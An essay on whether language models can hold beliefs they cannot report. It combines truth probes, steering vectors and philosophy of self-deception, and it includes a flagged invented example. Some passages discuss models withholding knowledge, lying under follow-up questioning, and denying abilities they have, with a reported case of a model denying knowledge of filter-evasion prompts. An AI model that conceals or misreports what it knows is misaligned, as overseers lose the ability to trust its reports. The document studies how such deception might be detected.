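# Inaccessibility to self-report as the mark of unconscious belief in language models

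## The question and the ideas it rests on

Self-deceivers, in the minimal sense, hold a false view against the evidence because of some motive or emotion, and perhaps behave as if they suspect the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) shows that philosophers dispute nearly everything beyond that minimum. On avowal-gap accounts, the self-deceiver avows a proposition p while holding a contrary belief, not-p, that they cannot avow. To avow p is to state it sincerely in the first person, as in "p" or "I believe that p", and so to commit oneself to it. Large language models can look like self-deceivers of this kind, because a model may assert p while measurements of its internal workings point to not-p.

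Suppose a user asks a model whether the statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" is true, and the model answers yes. At the same time, a probe, which is a small classifier that takes the model's internal numbers as input, gives the statement an 11% chance of being true. In the usual shorthand, the probe reads "false". *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) used this sentence in its prompts, but the wrong answer is invented. The example uses an easy fact so that ignorance is an unlikely explanation of the answer.

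Showing that the model unconsciously believes the statement is false takes more than its "yes" and the probe reading. It requires evidence that the probe tracks what the model treats as true, and that this affects what the model does. It also requires evidence that the "yes" is sincere and that the model could not have reported the contrary state under better questioning.

### Activations and probes

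A model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). The model turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Every layer computes something from the vectors and adds the result to them, so each token's vector gradually takes in information from the text before it. The vector for "bat" might start out with features of both the animal and the sport, then lose the animal features if "baseball" came earlier. The model uses the last vector in the last layer to compute a probability for every possible next token. The numbers it produces along the way are its activations. GPT-2-XL, a small model from 2019, has 1,600 of them per token at each layer, and current models have many thousands.

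Nobody can read such a list by eye, so researchers train probes. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, compare a probe to a method for telling, from a brain scan alone, whether the person in the scanner believes the claim they are thinking about. The probe receives only the activations, not the sentence itself.

Training one takes a few steps. The researcher collects statements with known truth values, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", runs each through the model, and saves the activation vector *a* at one chosen layer and one chosen token. Each vector gets a label, 1 for true and 0 for false. A logistic probe then computes

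P(true) = σ(α + β·*a*), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here β is a list of weights, one for each number in *a*, and α is a constant. The product β·*a* multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and σ converts the total to a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts α and β until the outputs are close to the labels, without changing the language model. Researchers usually fit the probe on 80% of the statements and test it on the remaining 20%. In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), which follows this procedure, accuracy peaked in the middle layers.

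A made-up model with only two activations per token shows how the formula works. Suppose true statements cluster around the point (2, 2) and false ones around (0, 0), and training gives β = (1.5, 1.5) and α = −3. A typical true statement then scores 1.5×2 + 1.5×2 − 3 = 3, and σ(3) is about 0.95. A typical false one scores −3, and σ(−3) is about 0.05. The boundary between the two readings is the straight line where the two activations add up to 2, which is why people call the probe linear. If the Chicago sentence lands at (0.4, 0.2), its score is −2.1 and the output is 0.11.

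A working probe detects a truth representation, which is a pattern in the activations that distinguishes statements the model treats as true from those it treats as false. One reason to expect such patterns is that they can help a model predict text. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer toy model on data in which true statements tend to appear with other true statements and false ones with other false ones, so telling the two apart helps to predict what comes next. The model first memorised individual facts, and only later, over a much longer stretch of training, learned to separate true from false linearly.

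The training labels record what is true, but the definition concerns what the model *treats* as true. On easy facts these coincide, as do many other properties, such as being widely believed or easy to verify. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein found that one set of probes, trained on statements without the word "not", fell from above 80% accuracy to between 40% and 60% when tested on negated sentences, so those probes had not learned to detect truth in general. Marks and Tegmark worried that probes might track how probable a text is instead of whether it is true. Negated sentences help separate the two. The model they studied rated "France" the most likely country after "The city of Paris is not in", which makes the probable sentence false. Probes that they trained only to tell likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on some datasets of this kind.

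The answer that the model is about to give is another stand-in, and it matters more for the Chicago case. Marks and Tegmark ran a model on a prompt ending with the Chicago sentence, then on the same prompt with "Toronto" in its place, and pasted activations from the Toronto run into the Chicago run, one position and layer at a time. The model's verdict shifted towards "true" when they pasted at any of three places: the name of the city, the end of the statement, and the end of the prompt. Because the activations at the end of the prompt already encode the coming "TRUE" or "FALSE", Marks and Tegmark looked for truth at the end of the statement. The probes in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025), by contrast, take their input from the token just before the answer and learn to predict the answer that the model is instructed to give. If such a probe disagreed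 with the model's answer, the natural conclusion would be that the probe was wrong.

A mismatch between probe and answer is worth interpreting only if the training data includes cases where the model's answer differs from the truth. Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, added two copies of their training questions, one with an instruction always to answer yes and the other with an instruction always to answer no, and kept the true labels. A probe that only predicted the model's answer would fail on half of the added data.

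### Steering

Steering changes a model's activations while it runs, usually by adding a vector to them, whereas a probe only reads them. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) make such a vector from just two prompts. They run the model on "Love" and on "Hate", record the activations at the same layer each time, and subtract the second set from the first. They multiply the difference by a number that sets the strength, then add the result at that layer while the model processes a new prompt. Given "I hate you because", the unsteered model produced an insult, while the steered model continued with "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever." When they added a wedding vector at the best layer of GPT-2-XL, more than 90% of the continuations contained wedding words, compared with about 2% without it.

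Steering is less dependable than such examples suggest. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) reports that the effect varies from one input to the next, and that on some inputs the vector has no effect or the opposite of the intended one. Strong steering also degrades the model's text. A failed attempt to steer a model is therefore weak evidence that it lacks the representation.

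For truth, the natural vector runs from the average false statement to the average true one. In the two-number model, that vector is (2, 2). Adding it moves the Chicago sentence from (0.4, 0.2) to (2.4, 2.2) and raises the probe's output from 0.11 to 0.98. The probe's output had to rise as a matter of arithmetic, so the important question is whether the language model's own answers also change.

Marks and Tegmark tested this on statements about the meanings of Spanish words, using vectors derived from statements about cities. They scored the effect so that 0 means no change and 1 means that the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones. In LLaMA-2-13B, a model from Meta, the difference between the averages scored 0.85. The direction that logistic regression found in the same data scored only 0.33, although the two probes classified the Spanish statements about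 equally well. So a probe can read truth values accurately along a direction that has relatively little effect on the model's answers. As a control, a vector built from likely and unlikely text that stated no facts scored 0.70, perhaps because the true statements in the Spanish set were also very often the probable ones. Steering can therefore show that a direction affects the answers without showing that it represents truth.

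### Why the report may be missing

Nothing in the model's "yes" reflects what the probe picks up. That could come about in several ways, and they call for different tests.

The state may simply be *unreported*. The user asked about Chicago and got an answer, but nobody asked how sure the model was or rephrased the question. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, think that questioning a model is often enough to find out what it believes in a given context, if its answers stay consistent across rephrasings.

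The state may also be *withheld*, meaning that the model could report it but doesn't because of some pressure, such as an instruction or training that rewarded denials. Smith and colleagues point out that interrogation is unreliable in this case, because a model that is keeping up a lie may well lie in reply to follow-up questions too. The researcher has to change the circumstances and see whether the model reports the state once the pressure is removed.

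A state is *inaccessible* when the model cannot report it even if someone asks well and the model is free to answer. Only this condition fits an avowal-gap account, in which a self-deceiver sincerely says "yes" but cannot avow the belief that the answer is "no". An unreported belief is an ordinary belief that nobody has asked about, and people have thousands of those. A model that withholds a belief is insincere when it says "yes", so it is more like a liar than a self-deceiver.

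Kaiser and Enderby report a real case that resembles the Chicago one and shows how hard it is to tell withheld knowledge from inaccessible knowledge. They asked Qwen3-32b, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, whether it knew about subjects that companies train models to be guarded about, such as how people construct prompts to get around content filters. When the model denied having the knowledge, the logistic probe gave "yes" a probability close to one. On some of these questions, the model said yes about language models in general but no about "you", which looks like withholding. But two other kinds of probe, trained on the same data, did not diverge from the model's denials. The logistic probe had also been trained on questions about forbidden knowledge in other fields, all on the assumption that the model has that knowledge, so it may have learned to predict yes whenever a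 question sounds illicit. Smith and colleagues leave open whether a model that denies an ability it plainly has is aware of having it. If it isn't, the case looks less like withholding and more like inaccessibility, though Kaiser and Enderby's measurements would be the same.

Inaccessibility is hard to establish because it is a claim about all the good questions that someone might have asked. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) found that for 9% of its factual questions, a probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate, yet the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts. This is a strong candidate for inaccessibility, but it does not settle the matter, because each question was asked in only one wording and the model was answering it, not reporting what it took to be true. Repetition alone did not bring out the answer, but another prompt might.

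### Two questions

One question is whether the model can report the representation, and another is whether a representation it cannot report is a belief at all. Some experiments on the first question use steering to plant a known concept in the model's activations and then ask the model whether it notices anything. If the model failed to report the concept, that would not settle the second question, because a model presumably computes a great deal that it cannot report and that nobody would call a belief.

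Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for calling a representation belief-like, each a matter of degree. *Accuracy* requires that the probe be right about facts the model can be expected to know. *Coherence* requires, in the Chicago example, that the probe read "true" for "Chicago is not in Canada" and give the same verdict on paraphrases. *Uniformity* requires that the same α and β work for Spanish vocabulary as well as for cities. *Use* requires that the model draw on the representation, as one draws on a belief, in working out what to write. Accuracy alone doesn't show that a representation is belief-like. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) observes that whether an output is correct depends on how it relates to the world, and a model need not represent that relation at all.

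Use is the hardest standard to meet in the Chicago case, because the only behaviour on record, the "yes", goes against the reading. Other evidence of use could come from asking the same model, in the same conversation, whether an American flying from Boston to Chicago needs a passport. If it says no, but starts saying yes when a researcher steers the Chicago sentence towards "true", then the "false" reading functions partly as a belief. This evidence would still be weaker than it is for people, whose actions can contradict their words. Smith and colleagues note that a model in plain conversation can only produce words, so the passport answer is one more utterance, and it is not obvious which of the two answers should count as what the model believes. They suggest that models which act, by running code or operating software, may give clearer evidence.

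## What philosophers mean by a belief that cannot be avowed

People's words and actions can conflict, and philosophers disagree about what such people believe. In one case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ellen says she is doing well in her biology class. She never looks at her test results, saying she knows she didn't miss anything. She rushes off when her teacher tries to speak to her after class, and she ignores an email from the teacher headed "your class performance". She feels a flash of dread at the prospect of reading it. Ellen seems to mean what she says about the class, yet she behaves like someone who knows it is false.

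Ellen may seem to believe both p and not-p. A person can hold two contradictory beliefs without ever considering them together, but holding both in full awareness seems impossible. Hilpinen therefore holds that contradictory beliefs amount to self-deception only if one of them is in some way hidden from the believer. Philosophers disagree about what is hidden from Ellen and whether it is a belief.

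### Audi's account

Robert Audi developed the best-known avowal-gap account in papers of 1982 and 1988, and refined it in *Self-Deception and Practical Reasoning* (Audi, 1989). Ellen is self-deceived, on this account, if she meets three conditions:

- *Belief.* She unconsciously knows that she is doing badly, or at least has a true unconscious belief that she is.
- *Avowal.* She sincerely avows that she is doing well, or is disposed to.
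- *Want.* She wants something, such as to be a good student, and this want helps to explain both why the belief is unconscious and why she avows the opposite.

Ellen does not also believe that she is doing well, because on Audi's view, as Mele (2012) notes in *When Are We Self-Deceived?*, nobody who is self-deceived about p has the false belief that p. She has only an avowal, which Porcher (2012), in *Against The Deflationary Account of Self-Deception*, describes as a disposition to affirm something verbally. Audi's account therefore doesn't require contradictory beliefs. Brian McLaughlin's account does include them. As Van Leeuwen (2013) describes it in the *International Encyclopedia of Ethics*, Ellen would have an accessible belief that she is doing well and an inaccessible belief that she isn't.

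Audi's account can be more or less demanding, depending on what "unconscious" means. On a strong reading, nothing could bring Ellen to recognise the belief. That would be odd, because it implies that people who came to see the truth about themselves in therapy had never been self-deceived. On a more moderate reading, Ellen cannot recognise the belief by ordinary reflection, but might with outside help or unusually searching self-scrutiny. This is closer to how psychoanalysts think of such states. Lockie (2003) defends the psychoanalytic idea in *Depth psychology and self-deception*, and writes that unconscious activities often come to light only indirectly, through skilled inference from slips, dreams and symptoms.

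If the moderate reading is right, an unconscious state in a language model can later become accessible to it. Suppose a model doesn't say that Chicago is not in Canada in response to any ordinary question, but does say so after further training. The training may have made an unconscious belief conscious, as therapy can, or it may have given the model a belief that it lacked. Either way, the later report doesn't show that the belief was accessible before. If a better-worded question brings out the report instead, the belief was merely unreported, because the question leaves the model's weights unchanged and gives it little new information. A long prompt that shows the model evidence about its own activations falls between further training and a better-worded question, much as an analyst's interpretations do.

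Audi's avowal condition also raises a puzzle about how Ellen can be sincere. People are normally sincere when they say what they believe, but Audi thinks Ellen doesn't believe what she says. She may be sincere because she isn't trying to mislead anyone, or because she thinks she believes it.

### Mistakes about one's own beliefs

Funkhouser (2005), in *Do the self-deceived get what they want?*, treats a mistake about one's own beliefs as central to self-deception. Ellen wants to believe that she is doing well, but she actually believes that she is doing badly. She ends up with a false higher-order belief, or belief about her beliefs, because she thinks she believes that she is doing well. This higher-order belief explains why she is sincere, and her actual belief explains why she runs from her teacher. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jordi Fernández (2013) holds a similar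 view.

*On the “Tension” Inherent in Self-Deception* (Lynch, 2012) retells one of Funkhouser's examples, about a woman called Nicole. She assures her friends and herself that her husband is not having an affair, but goes out of her way to avoid the places where she would find him with the other woman. It is hard to see how she would know which places to avoid if she didn't, at some level, believe what she denies.

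This account requires Nicole to be wrong about what she believes, but not unable to state that belief. She might realize her mistake as soon as a friend asked why she always takes the long way home, and she would still have been mistaken until then. Funkhouser and Fernández presumably have in mind a mistake that is harder to correct. But even if her mistake were hard to correct, she could still state the hidden belief. She might blurt out "he's with her again" when her husband is late, and an hour later insist that she has always believed him faithful.

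For a language model, this would make the researcher's job easier in one respect. The researcher would not have to show that no good question brings out the report, and a single false "I believe that Chicago is in Canada" might be enough. But the job would also be harder, because the sentence would have to express a belief about the model's own beliefs. A model can produce the words "I believe" just because people often put them in front of such statements, and a probe trained on facts about cities provides no evidence about whether the model has a belief about its own beliefs.

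Tamar Gendler (2007) thinks that self-deceivers are pretending. As Van Leeuwen explains the view, the person is caught up in a fantasy that feels like belief and has many of the same effects on behaviour, but isn't directed at the truth. In a case that Lynch takes from Gendler, a man with a terminal diagnosis denies that he is ill and argues against the doctors. He then gets the chance to take a drug that would cure the illness but harm anyone who didn't have it, and he takes the drug. Gendler infers that he believed all along that he was terminally ill.

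Someone can pretend that p and still be able to say that not-p. A child who uses a banana as a telephone can tell you that it's a banana, and the patient may be able to say, as he swallows the drug, that he is dying. Pretending also doesn't require being mistaken about what one believes, though someone deep in a fantasy may well be. So a model that fitted Audi's or McLaughlin's description would have to have an inaccessible belief, but one that fitted Gendler's would not.

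### Is there a contrary belief at all?

Mele thinks that ordinary self-deception involves no hidden belief. People deceive themselves if they acquire a false belief because a motive biased how they treated the evidence, when the evidence they have favours the opposite. For example, Rex receives a rejection from a journal and hopes that it was unwarranted. He decides that the referees misunderstood two complex points, although their criticisms were correct. He does this without first concluding that the referees are right and then hiding that conclusion from himself.

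Behaviour like Ellen's is a problem for this view, because someone who simply believed she was doing well would have no reason to dread her results. Mele answers that suspicion is enough to explain such behaviour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he applies this to Amélie Rorty's case of Dr Androvna, a cancer specialist who believes she doesn't have cancer but draws up a detailed will and writes uncharacteristically effusive letters that hint at a departure. To act this way, she needs only to think there is a significant chance she has cancer, and she could presumably admit that if someone asked.

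Lynch develops this reply by talking about degrees of conviction instead of belief. In an experiment by Ziva Kunda, students read an article claiming that caffeine put women at risk of a disease. On a six-point scale, the women who drank a lot of coffee rated their conviction at about 3 on average, and everyone else rated theirs at about 3.5. So a motive to doubt the article shifted people's confidence without turning believers into disbelievers. Lynch thinks self-deceivers rarely convince themselves completely, and that this explains their mixed behaviour. For example, someone who is unsure of recovering from an illness can sensibly write a will and also book a summer holiday.

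Uncertainty can make a language model look conflicted in the same way. If a user demands a yes or a no, a model that is almost evenly split will still give an answer that looks definite. Researchers can check for this by looking at the probabilities the model assigns to the two words. If it assigns 55% to "yes" and 45% to "no", a contrary probe reading is little reason to suspect a hidden belief. Uncertainty is a poor explanation, however, when the model assigns 99% to "yes" and the probe estimates only an 11% chance that the statement is true.

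Philosophers use the term *deep-conflict cases* for people whose behaviour seems too one-sided to be explained by mere suspicion. Gendler's patient may be one. If the drug only made healthy people queasy, he might take it even if he thought he had just a one-in-ten chance of being ill. His case counts as deep conflict only if the harm is so severe that nobody would risk it without being fairly sure of the diagnosis.

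Lynch agrees that people in deep-conflict cases know the truth, and argues that this is why they aren't self-deceived. The patient risks nothing by saying that he is well, but he would die if he refused the drug and was wrong. His choice to take the drug is therefore better evidence of his belief than his words are, and it suggests that he never believed he was well. Lynch calls someone who knows an unpleasant truth and avoids thinking about it an escapist.

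Funkhouser can reply that the patient is deceived about his own mind, even if he isn't deceived about his illness. Audi makes the opposite objection, that people who simply believe a falsehood against the evidence are deluded, not self-deceived. Funkhouser once made the same distinction but, Lynch reports, later abandoned it as ad hoc and accepted both groups as self-deceived.

Another objection to Audi seems harder to answer. Van Leeuwen describes a businesswoman who has seen the signs that her company will fail, maintains that things are picking up, and takes out a loan expecting profits. If her optimism is only an avowal that affects little besides what she says, it is hard to see why she would risk money on it. Her willingness to take that risk meets Lynch's own standard for believing that the company will recover. Her case fits Mele's or McLaughlin's account better than Audi's.

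Lynch's argument matters for language models, even though it makes little difference whether we call their deep-conflict cases self-deception. The more evidence researchers gather that a model relies on Chicago not being in Canada, the more its "yes" looks like something it says while knowing better. An escapist could admit the truth, so an avowal-gap case would also need separate evidence that the model cannot admit it.

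### The motive

Innocent mistakes are not self-deception. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of people who misread an encyclopedia article and so cause themselves to believe something false. They deceive themselves only if a motive helps explain the false belief in the right way. Lockie makes a similar point about what people fail to notice in themselves. Someone who can't attend to a fact because of a stroke or a tumour has misperceived but hasn't engaged in self-deception. If a model can't report a representation just because the representation isn't connected to the part of the model that produces reports, its failure is like the stroke patient's and isn't self-deception either.

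Companies train models to say some things about themselves and to avoid others, which looks more like a motive, but the motive belongs to the companies. Audi considers someone who wants to have their brain manipulated, which leads a neuropsychologist to produce the states that the account describes. The want helps cause those states, but only through the neuropsychologist's intervention. To exclude such cases, Audi added that the want must explain the states "non-waywardly", though he allowed that this case might be artificially induced self-deception. A model that developers have trained to deny something is even further from the normal case, because the model never had the want.

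Mele's account requires less. One of his examples is Beth, a twelve-year-old whose father recently died. She enjoys looking at photographs that show her as the centre of his affection, and finds those that show a sibling there painful. She therefore looks mostly at the photographs of herself, and comes to believe, wrongly, that she was his favourite. Lockie observes that this is a kind of conditioning. The pleasure and pain direct Beth's attention, and no part of her mind has to know the truth and conceal it.

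Reinforcement learning also strengthens some of a model's outputs and weakens others in training, according to reward. A model rewarded for denying that it knows something could end up denying it without ever having wanted to. The comparison with Beth is imperfect because she feels her own comfort as she turns the pages, whereas the reward signal acts on the model only during training and leaves just the habit of denial by the time anyone asks the question.

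Lockie thinks many cases are unlike Beth's. Sam, another of Mele's examples, ignores the signs that his wife, Sally, is having an affair. Sally's working late becomes painful only once Sam has worked out, at some level, what it suggests. Lockie concludes that one part of Sam's mind has recognised the affair and is keeping the knowledge from the rest. Mele disagrees, because evidence of an affair can be threatening even to someone who doesn't think it outweighs the evidence of fidelity.

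The contrast between Beth and Sam suggests two explanations for a model's denial that it has forbidden knowledge. Training may merely have taught the model to say no to questions about that knowledge, in which case it should say no whether or not it has the knowledge. Or something in the model may work as Lockie thinks Sam's mind does, in which case the denial should depend on the knowledge, because some process detects the representation and keeps it out of the answer. Steering could help to distinguish the two if researchers weakened the representation and checked whether the process that blocks the report became less active. A drop in its activity would establish a process with the function of a motive, though philosophers could still dispute whether it amounts to a want.

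There is no plausible motive of either sort in the Chicago case, so even if the model had an unconscious belief about the city, it would not be self-deceived on Audi's account.

### Two ways of knowing what one believes

A person can know that she has a belief and still be unable to avow it. In *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), Richard Moran describes a woman in psychoanalysis who is persuaded, by the analyst's interpretations and her own view of the evidence, that she feels betrayed by someone. But when she considers whether the person did betray her, she concludes that the answer is no, or she can't settle it. She can make a *self-attribution*, which is a statement that one has a belief, made as an observer might make it and without endorsing its content, but she cannot avow the belief, because that would mean sincerely saying that the person betrayed her.

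Her situation is strange because people don't usually find out what they believe by studying themselves. Gareth Evans pointed out in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982) that if someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you think about the state of the world, just as you would if they had asked whether there will be one. This normally works because considering the question draws on whatever you believe about it. It fails for Moran's patient because thinking about what the other person did doesn't draw on her belief. Ellen gets the wrong answer this way. She considers whether she is doing well, concludes that she is, and reports that she believes it.

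In *Expression and the Inner* (2003), David Finkelstein argues that a mental state is conscious if the person can express it merely by ascribing it to themselves. Saying "I'm angry with you" can express anger, as a scowl does. Saying "I must be angry with my father, because my therapist is sure of it" only describes the anger. By Finkelstein's criterion, that anger is still unconscious, even though the speaker knows about it.

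Suppose that a model says, "I detect a representation in me that Chicago is not in Canada, but Chicago is in Canada." If it would not have said the first part without the representation, the model has correctly attributed the state to itself. But it hasn't avowed that Chicago is not in Canada, because it asserts the opposite. Like Moran's patient, it passes a test of self-attribution and fails Finkelstein's test. In ordinary conversation, "I believe it isn't, but it is" sounds absurd because the speaker seems to take back what they have just said. The remark makes sense only if the speaker is describing their own belief as they would describe someone else's.

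A model can also avow a belief without being able to detect or describe its own activations. Asked "Do you believe that Chicago is in Canada?", it may reply "No, I believe it's in the United States" simply by working out where Chicago is. If the reply expresses what the model believes, it is an avowal. A correct answer of this kind is therefore no evidence that the model monitors its internal states. A model's failure to notice a concept that researchers have planted in its activations doesn't by itself make its beliefs unconscious in Finkelstein's sense.

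Accounts of self-deception differ on which kind of access matters. Hilpinen cites the psychologists Harold Sackeim and Ruben Gur, who hold that the self-deceiver is unaware of having one of the two beliefs. Moran's patient stops meeting that condition once the analyst convinces her that she has the belief. She still can't avow it, so a looser avowal-gap account could still count her as self-deceived, provided she also sincerely avows the opposite. The model with the odd remark about Chicago would be in the same position, if its representation is a belief.

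### When a hidden state is not a belief

Stephen Stich treated inaccessibility as a reason to doubt that a state is a belief. "Beliefs and Subdoxastic States" (1978) is about states that help to produce beliefs but aren't beliefs, which Stich called *subdoxastic*. When a sentence strikes you as ungrammatical, your mind is presumably relying on stored rules of grammar, but unless you have studied linguistics you probably can't say what they are. Audi would call an inaccessible belief unconscious, but Stich's argument suggests that the inaccessible state may not be a belief at all.

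Stich's other sign of a subdoxastic state is inferential isolation. Beliefs combine freely to produce new ones. Suppose you think that if a certain rule of grammar holds, then the linguist Noam Chomsky is mistaken. If you also believe that the rule holds, you will probably conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. If your mind only uses the rule to process sentences, you won't draw that conclusion, because the stored rule can't combine with your belief about Chomsky.

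Unconscious beliefs and subdoxastic states are both hard to report, so they must differ mainly in what else they do. Ellen's belief that she is doing badly affects how she treats her teacher, her inbox and her old tests. If the school appointed a new adviser, she would probably avoid the adviser too, since she knows an adviser would discuss how she is doing. Her stored rules of grammar, which are subdoxastic, do little besides help her produce and understand sentences.

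A similar test for a model would use a conditional that it can't have learned in training. A researcher might write: "If Chicago is in Canada, the file you need is in the red folder. If it isn't, the file is in the blue folder. Open the file." A model that says Chicago is in Canada but opens the blue folder seems to have used the information that Chicago isn't in Canada in a new inference. If steering the representation towards "true" makes it open the red folder instead, that is good evidence that the information came from that representation. The test also follows Lynch's advice to look at choices that carry a penalty, insofar as opening the wrong folder makes the model fail its task.

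An unconscious belief cannot be completely integrated, that is, available for every inference. If it were, it could combine with the instruction "If Chicago isn't in Canada, say so", and the model would report that Chicago isn't in Canada. An unconscious belief must therefore be available for many purposes without the model being able to avow it.

Philosophers who divide the mind into parts need a barrier of this kind. Baghramian and Nicholson, in *The Puzzle of Self-Deception*, discuss José Bermúdez's suggestion that a self-deceiver's two beliefs could be "inferentially insulated" from each other. This is much less isolation than Stich has in mind, because each belief could still combine with the rest of what the person thinks. But Baghramian and Nicholson note that it is unclear what would maintain a barrier between accessible and inaccessible beliefs, and they question how far a belief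 could be genuinely inaccessible and still substantively affect judgements about accessible ones.

Ellen's wish to be a good student would explain why her belief affects which corridor she walks down but not what she says about her grades. Without a motive, such a selective gap needs another explanation. On sensitive topics, it might be that training penalised particular statements. A similar explanation is unlikely for Chicago's location, so if a representation of it never affects the model's answer, it is more natural to suppose that the representation is isolated from much else as well.

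None of Herrmann and Levinstein's four standards for belief-like representations concerns access. A representation could meet all four even if the model can't report it, which is what Audi's belief condition requires. The standards differ in how well they exclude subdoxastic states. Stored rules of grammar, which are subdoxastic, are mostly right about which sentences are acceptable, so they do well on accuracy. They give consistent verdicts on related sentences, which is a kind of coherence, and they apply to sentences on any subject, which is a kind of uniformity. People also use them all the time, which bears on the fourth standard, use.

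The rules lack the variety of uses that a belief has, so the standard of use has to require more than an effect on the output. Marks and Tegmark's steering led a model to label false statements as true, which showed that a direction affected one kind of answer. A belief about Chicago should also affect what the model says about passports and which folder it opens.

Real models may fall in the middle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Porcher advises against attributing either belief to self-deceivers, because they neither fully believe p nor fully fail to believe it. Suppose a model opens the blue folder, as it should if Chicago is not in Canada, but then tells an American in Boston to take a passport to Chicago. More probing might reveal exactly which tasks the representation affects, but there might still be no definite answer to what the model believes about Chicago.

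## How psychologists show that a person cannot report a state

Psychologists were comparing what people say with their bodily responses and reaction times long before anyone trained a probe. More than once, they concluded that people could not report a state, and others then pointed out simpler explanations for the results.

### Recordings of one's own voice

People often fail to recognise recordings of their own voice. In *Self-Deception: A Concept in Search of a Phenomenon*, Gur and Sackeim (1979) used these mistakes to look for self-deception. Participants listened to recorded voices and said whose they were, while the researchers measured their skin conductance, which rises with sweating. When participants wrongly said a voice wasn't theirs, their skin still responded as it usually does when people recognise their own voice.

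Gur and Sackeim set four conditions for self-deception. A person must hold two contradictory beliefs, hold them at the same time, be unaware of one, and have a motive for being unaware of it. In an experiment with 60 undergraduates, they took the spoken answer as evidence of one belief and the skin response during that answer as evidence of the other. Several checks, some hidden from the participants, indicated that they didn't know they were making mistakes. Correlational data suggested that the mistakes were motivated.

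To test the motive directly, Gur and Sackeim gave another 60 undergraduates an experience of success or failure before playing the voices. Those who had failed misidentified their own voice more often, and those who had succeeded misidentified other people's voices more often. The researchers had predicted both results, presumably because someone who has just failed would rather not be confronted with themselves.

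The spoken "that's not me" is like the model's "yes" about Chicago being in Canada, and the skin response is like the probe reading. In both cases, the person or model gives one answer while the measurement is the one that normally accompanies the opposite answer. A probe is more specific than skin conductance because researchers train it to tell true statements from false ones, whereas people sweat for many reasons.

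Douglas and Gibbins (1983) showed why this lack of specificity matters by using the voices of participants' acquaintances. They found much the same mismatch between answers and skin responses, though few people have a motive to hide from themselves that they are listening to an acquaintance. In *Voice recognition and self-deception*, Gibbins and Douglas (1985) concluded that self-deception isn't needed to explain the original results. Perhaps the skin responds to familiar voices. A participant could then believe "this isn't my voice" and, at some level, "I know this voice" without contradiction. Probes need a similar control, such as the sentences that Marks and Tegmark used to separate true text from merely probable text.

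Sackeim and Gur replied that their case also rested on the experiments that varied people's motives. Gibbins and Douglas thought those results had plausible alternative explanations too. One possibility is that people become less willing to claim any voice as their own after failing, and more willing after succeeding. They would then miss their own voice more often after failure and claim other people's voices more often after success, even if neither group had a hidden belief.

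Some of the mistakes people make in recognising voices probably have no special motive. In *Bone conduction facilitates self-other voice discrimination*, participants recognised unaltered recordings of their own voice only 79% of the time, although nothing in the experiment gave them a special reason to avoid recognising themselves. They also mistook a familiar person's voice for their own on 17% of trials, and a stranger's on 13%.

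PsyPost's *Your body exhibits subtle physiological changes when you engage in self-deception* describes a later experiment in which participants' sweat gland activity was low when they told the truth, high when they actively deceived, and in between when they were unsure how well they had performed. The article treats the intermediate level as a trace of unconscious deception, but participants might have sweated more simply because they were unsure.

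Mele's more basic objection is that the skin might react to a person's own voice at a lower threshold than the person needs to believe, even unconsciously, that the voice is theirs. The skin response would then indicate a subdoxastic state, like the stored rules of grammar that Stich discussed. Sackeim and Gur protested that if only self-reports count as evidence of belief, nobody could ever test whether people have beliefs they can't report. Mele answered that he accepts physiological evidence of belief in general, and was disputing only what they had inferred from the skin responses. His answer seems right, because a skin response has too many possible causes, but a measure with fewer could be better evidence of belief.

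### Predicting one's own implicit attitudes

The Implicit Association Test (IAT) measures how quickly people sort words and pictures. A participant might press one key for both white faces and pleasant words, and another for both Black faces and unpleasant words. The pairings then switch, and if the participant slows down, the score indicates an implicit preference for white people.

Many people who get such a score deny having the preference, so psychologists often concluded that implicit attitudes are unconscious. But some of these people may know about the preference and not admit it. Nier (2005) and others found that stated and implicit attitudes differ more in people strongly motivated not to appear biased.

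Hahn, Judd, Hirsh and Blair (2014) asked people to predict their IAT results for five pairs of social groups before they took the tests. They then correlated each person's five predictions with that person's five scores. On the whole, people predicted the pattern of their scores accurately, which would be surprising if they had no access to these attitudes.

The result has held up in replications. *Awareness of implicit attitudes revisited* combined 17 that the original author ran or closely supervised, and found an average correlation of 0.56 after correction (0.61 in laboratory studies and 0.37 in online ones). *Awareness and Calibration* found that people can also predict their implicit reactions to baked goods, with a median correlation of 0.59.

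A high correlation between predicted and actual scores doesn't mean that people know how strong their attitudes are. Suppose someone predicts scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and gets 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. The correlation is a perfect 1, although every prediction is half the actual score. Goedderz (2023) reports that people who accurately predict the pattern of their results also systematically underestimate and mislabel those results, and that people are often surprised by their results. Similarly, a model's stated doubt could rise and fall with the probe's output but always be too low.

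People might also predict their scores accurately without detecting anything in themselves. If you know which groups your society looks down on, and how you feel about those groups when you think about them, you can guess your scores fairly well. Kurdi, Melnikoff and Morris, in *Awareness of Experimentally Created Implicit Attitudes*, object that the earlier tests all used well-known targets, such as racial groups, which people already know a lot about.

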